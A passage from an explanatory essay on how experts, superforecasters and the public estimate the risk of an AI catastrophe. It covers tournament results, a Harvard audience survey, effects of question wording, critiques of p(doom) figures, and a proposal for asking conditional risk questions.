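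The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, but neither had changed its estimate much, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

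The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They expected one of the most informative events they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty. Moving a skeptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, and hardly anything that could happen in a few years would be evidence that strong.

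The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed much less over a longer period. When the question covered a thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The broader definition accounts for some of this, but many of the skeptics evidently accept that AI could go badly wrong and doubt that it will happen this century. An earlier arrival date should matter a great deal to them.

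By 2025, enough of the tournament's short-term questions had been settled for the Forecasting Research Institute to score the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning the Mathematical Olympiad gold that Robins mentioned, compared with the superforecasters' 2.3%.

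Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship with their views on extinction. Someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether a superintelligence would obey. The finding removes one reason for deferring to the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it doesn't support 3% or 20% either.

Short-term forecasts are more useful for testing timelines. Epoch AI examined predictions for 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups therefore disagreed at least partly about something a test could measure within a year.

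### One evening at Harvard

Newcomers change their minds much more easily than the tournament's forecasters did. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes, then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the audience's answers on AI existential risk before and after the event.

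Both surveys used a version of the general AI Impacts question with the added assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Among those 89, the average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimate, 6 lowering it and 54 keeping the same answer.

| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
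|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. The "experts" rated their own knowledge, and their result consists of two people changing their minds. The pattern among the other groups is stronger, and it makes sense, because people learn less from an argument they have already heard.

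It is harder to say whether the newcomers became better informed. They chose to attend a talk with an alarming message and knew roughly what the speaker would argue. By conservation of expected evidence, they should not have expected to leave more worried on average. A 12-point rise suggests that the case was stronger than they had anticipated, or that an hour with a persuasive speaker sways people more than it should. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may understand human values better. But no skeptic gave a talk of equal length, and the speaker is a co-author of the study.

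Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt pressure to give higher answers. They surveyed people the same evening, so the results can't show whether the change lasted a month. Their headline figure, the median, also exaggerates the change. It rose from 50% to 70%, while the average rose by about 6 points, because respondents chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80% and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

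### How fragile the answers are

The largest effect of wording appeared in a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public. Respondents asked in the ordinary way gave a median 5% chance of human extinction. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million.

In *FAQ*, Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean a minuscule number. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all made the same mistake. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't. These are good arguments about researchers, but they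 are less reassuring about the public, whose 5% seems to have meant little more than "unlikely".

Dates also depend on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same milestone can shift its date by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the 13-year change from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions both times, so framing does not explain that change, but the size of the framing effect makes the year 2047 weak evidence by itself.

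The response rate was 15%, so the people who did not reply could also have changed the result. Grace has checked for this more carefully than most. About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few people quit over the question about extinction. Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so worried activists do not account for that figure.

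If people who barely remember thinking about the subject give the same answer as the whole group, then a concerned minority does not account for the 5%, but giving that answer does not seem to require much expertise either. It may be the number a busy person writes for something that sounds unlikely but not absurd.

However long forecasters deliberate, predictions made in 2022 about 2100 can't be scored in time to reward them for accuracy. The tournament's organizers instead rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say about distant risks. This gives participants a reason to take the question seriously, but also to stay close to the majority view.

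### Do the numbers lend false authority?

After Hubinger's 10% estimate made headlines in September 2026, Shendruk (2026) called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. She argues that when a famous researcher announces a probability of extinction, the public is relying on the researcher's reputation, not on data. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think forecasters have no knowledge or models that make their hunches about extinction better than anyone else's.

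Shendruk doesn't think averaging forecasts helps, and for this question she is largely right. A crowd can guess the weight of an ox because its members can all see it and make different mistakes. AI researchers have not seen a superintelligence, and if they share a mistaken picture of one, asking 2,778 of them will not remove the mistake. Grace and colleagues themselves report signs that these experts are not accurate forecasters.

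News coverage also distorts the figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines about a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity", but the survey had asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Grace considers combining the two a weakness, because nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

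Grace makes a modest case for the surveys. They show that some people who work on AI are worried about extinction, whatever the exact number. People used to assume that none were, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because a minister who lets companies race ahead for lack of reliable figures is still betting that the risk is low enough. She would rather hear the guesses of thousands of informed people than leave that bet unexamined, though she wants readers to treat them as rough estimates.

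The surveys are good enough to show that the danger deserves serious study, but far too rough to justify choosing between policies suited to a 5% risk and an 8% risk. Even the superforecasters' low figure, 0.38% by 2100, is not obviously negligible. Globaia converts it to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the 1-in-10,000 risk it gives as the limit for a single existing dam. No survey can rule out that the superforecasters' figure is ten times too high, which would make the comparison much weaker.

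Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who is told an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions about how the future would differ under different policies.

### Risk given both the date and the policy

The best-known surveys attach different conditions to their risk questions, or none.

| Survey | Event | Deadline | Condition | Typical answer |
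|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Existential catastrophe | None | Human-level AI arrives | 18% (mean) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | None | None | 5% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | None | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | None | 25% |
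| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | None | Companies largely unimpeded | 40–60% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | 2% or 10% |

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, first on the current course and then with cost-effective, reasonable precautions. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. On the current course, the experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With precautions, only five did, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

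These experts evidently believe that ordinary precautions would help a great deal. But a $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction, and the categories overlap, so they can't be added up into a p(doom). The experts also gave no separate answers for short and long AI timelines. LEAP varied the speed of progress but not the policy. None of these surveys collected risk estimates for each combination of speed and policy.

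An invented example shows what is missing. Dana and Ed both think that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and that a strong political response is 50% likely in either case.

| Situation | Dana's risk | Ed's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Early, weak politics | 18% | 18% |
| Early, strong politics | 16% | 4% |
| Late, weak politics | 16% − 12% = 4% | 16% |
| Late, strong politics | 2% | 2% |
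| **Overall** | **10%** | **10%** |

An ordinary survey would record the same 10% risk estimate for Dana and Ed. If governments then signed a treaty that guaranteed a strong response without changing when AI arrives, Dana's estimate would fall only to 9%, while Ed's would fall to 3%. If AI instead turned out to be arriving early, Dana's would rise to 17% and Ed's to 11%. Dana would advise a minister to buy time, while Ed would advise regulating now.

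A survey could collect all this with eight questions: four for the risks, three for the chances of the situations, and one for the overall risk. The last answer would be a check, because it should equal the average of the four risks, weighted by the chances of the situations. The separate answers would also show whether two experts who both put the overall risk at 10% agree on the risks and chances behind it. If the same people answered again a year later, researchers could see whether a higher median came from expecting AI sooner, expecting worse politics, or being more pessimistic about the technology itself. The answers would still be guesses, and respondents might interpret "strong politics" very differently unless the questionnaire described a particular policy.
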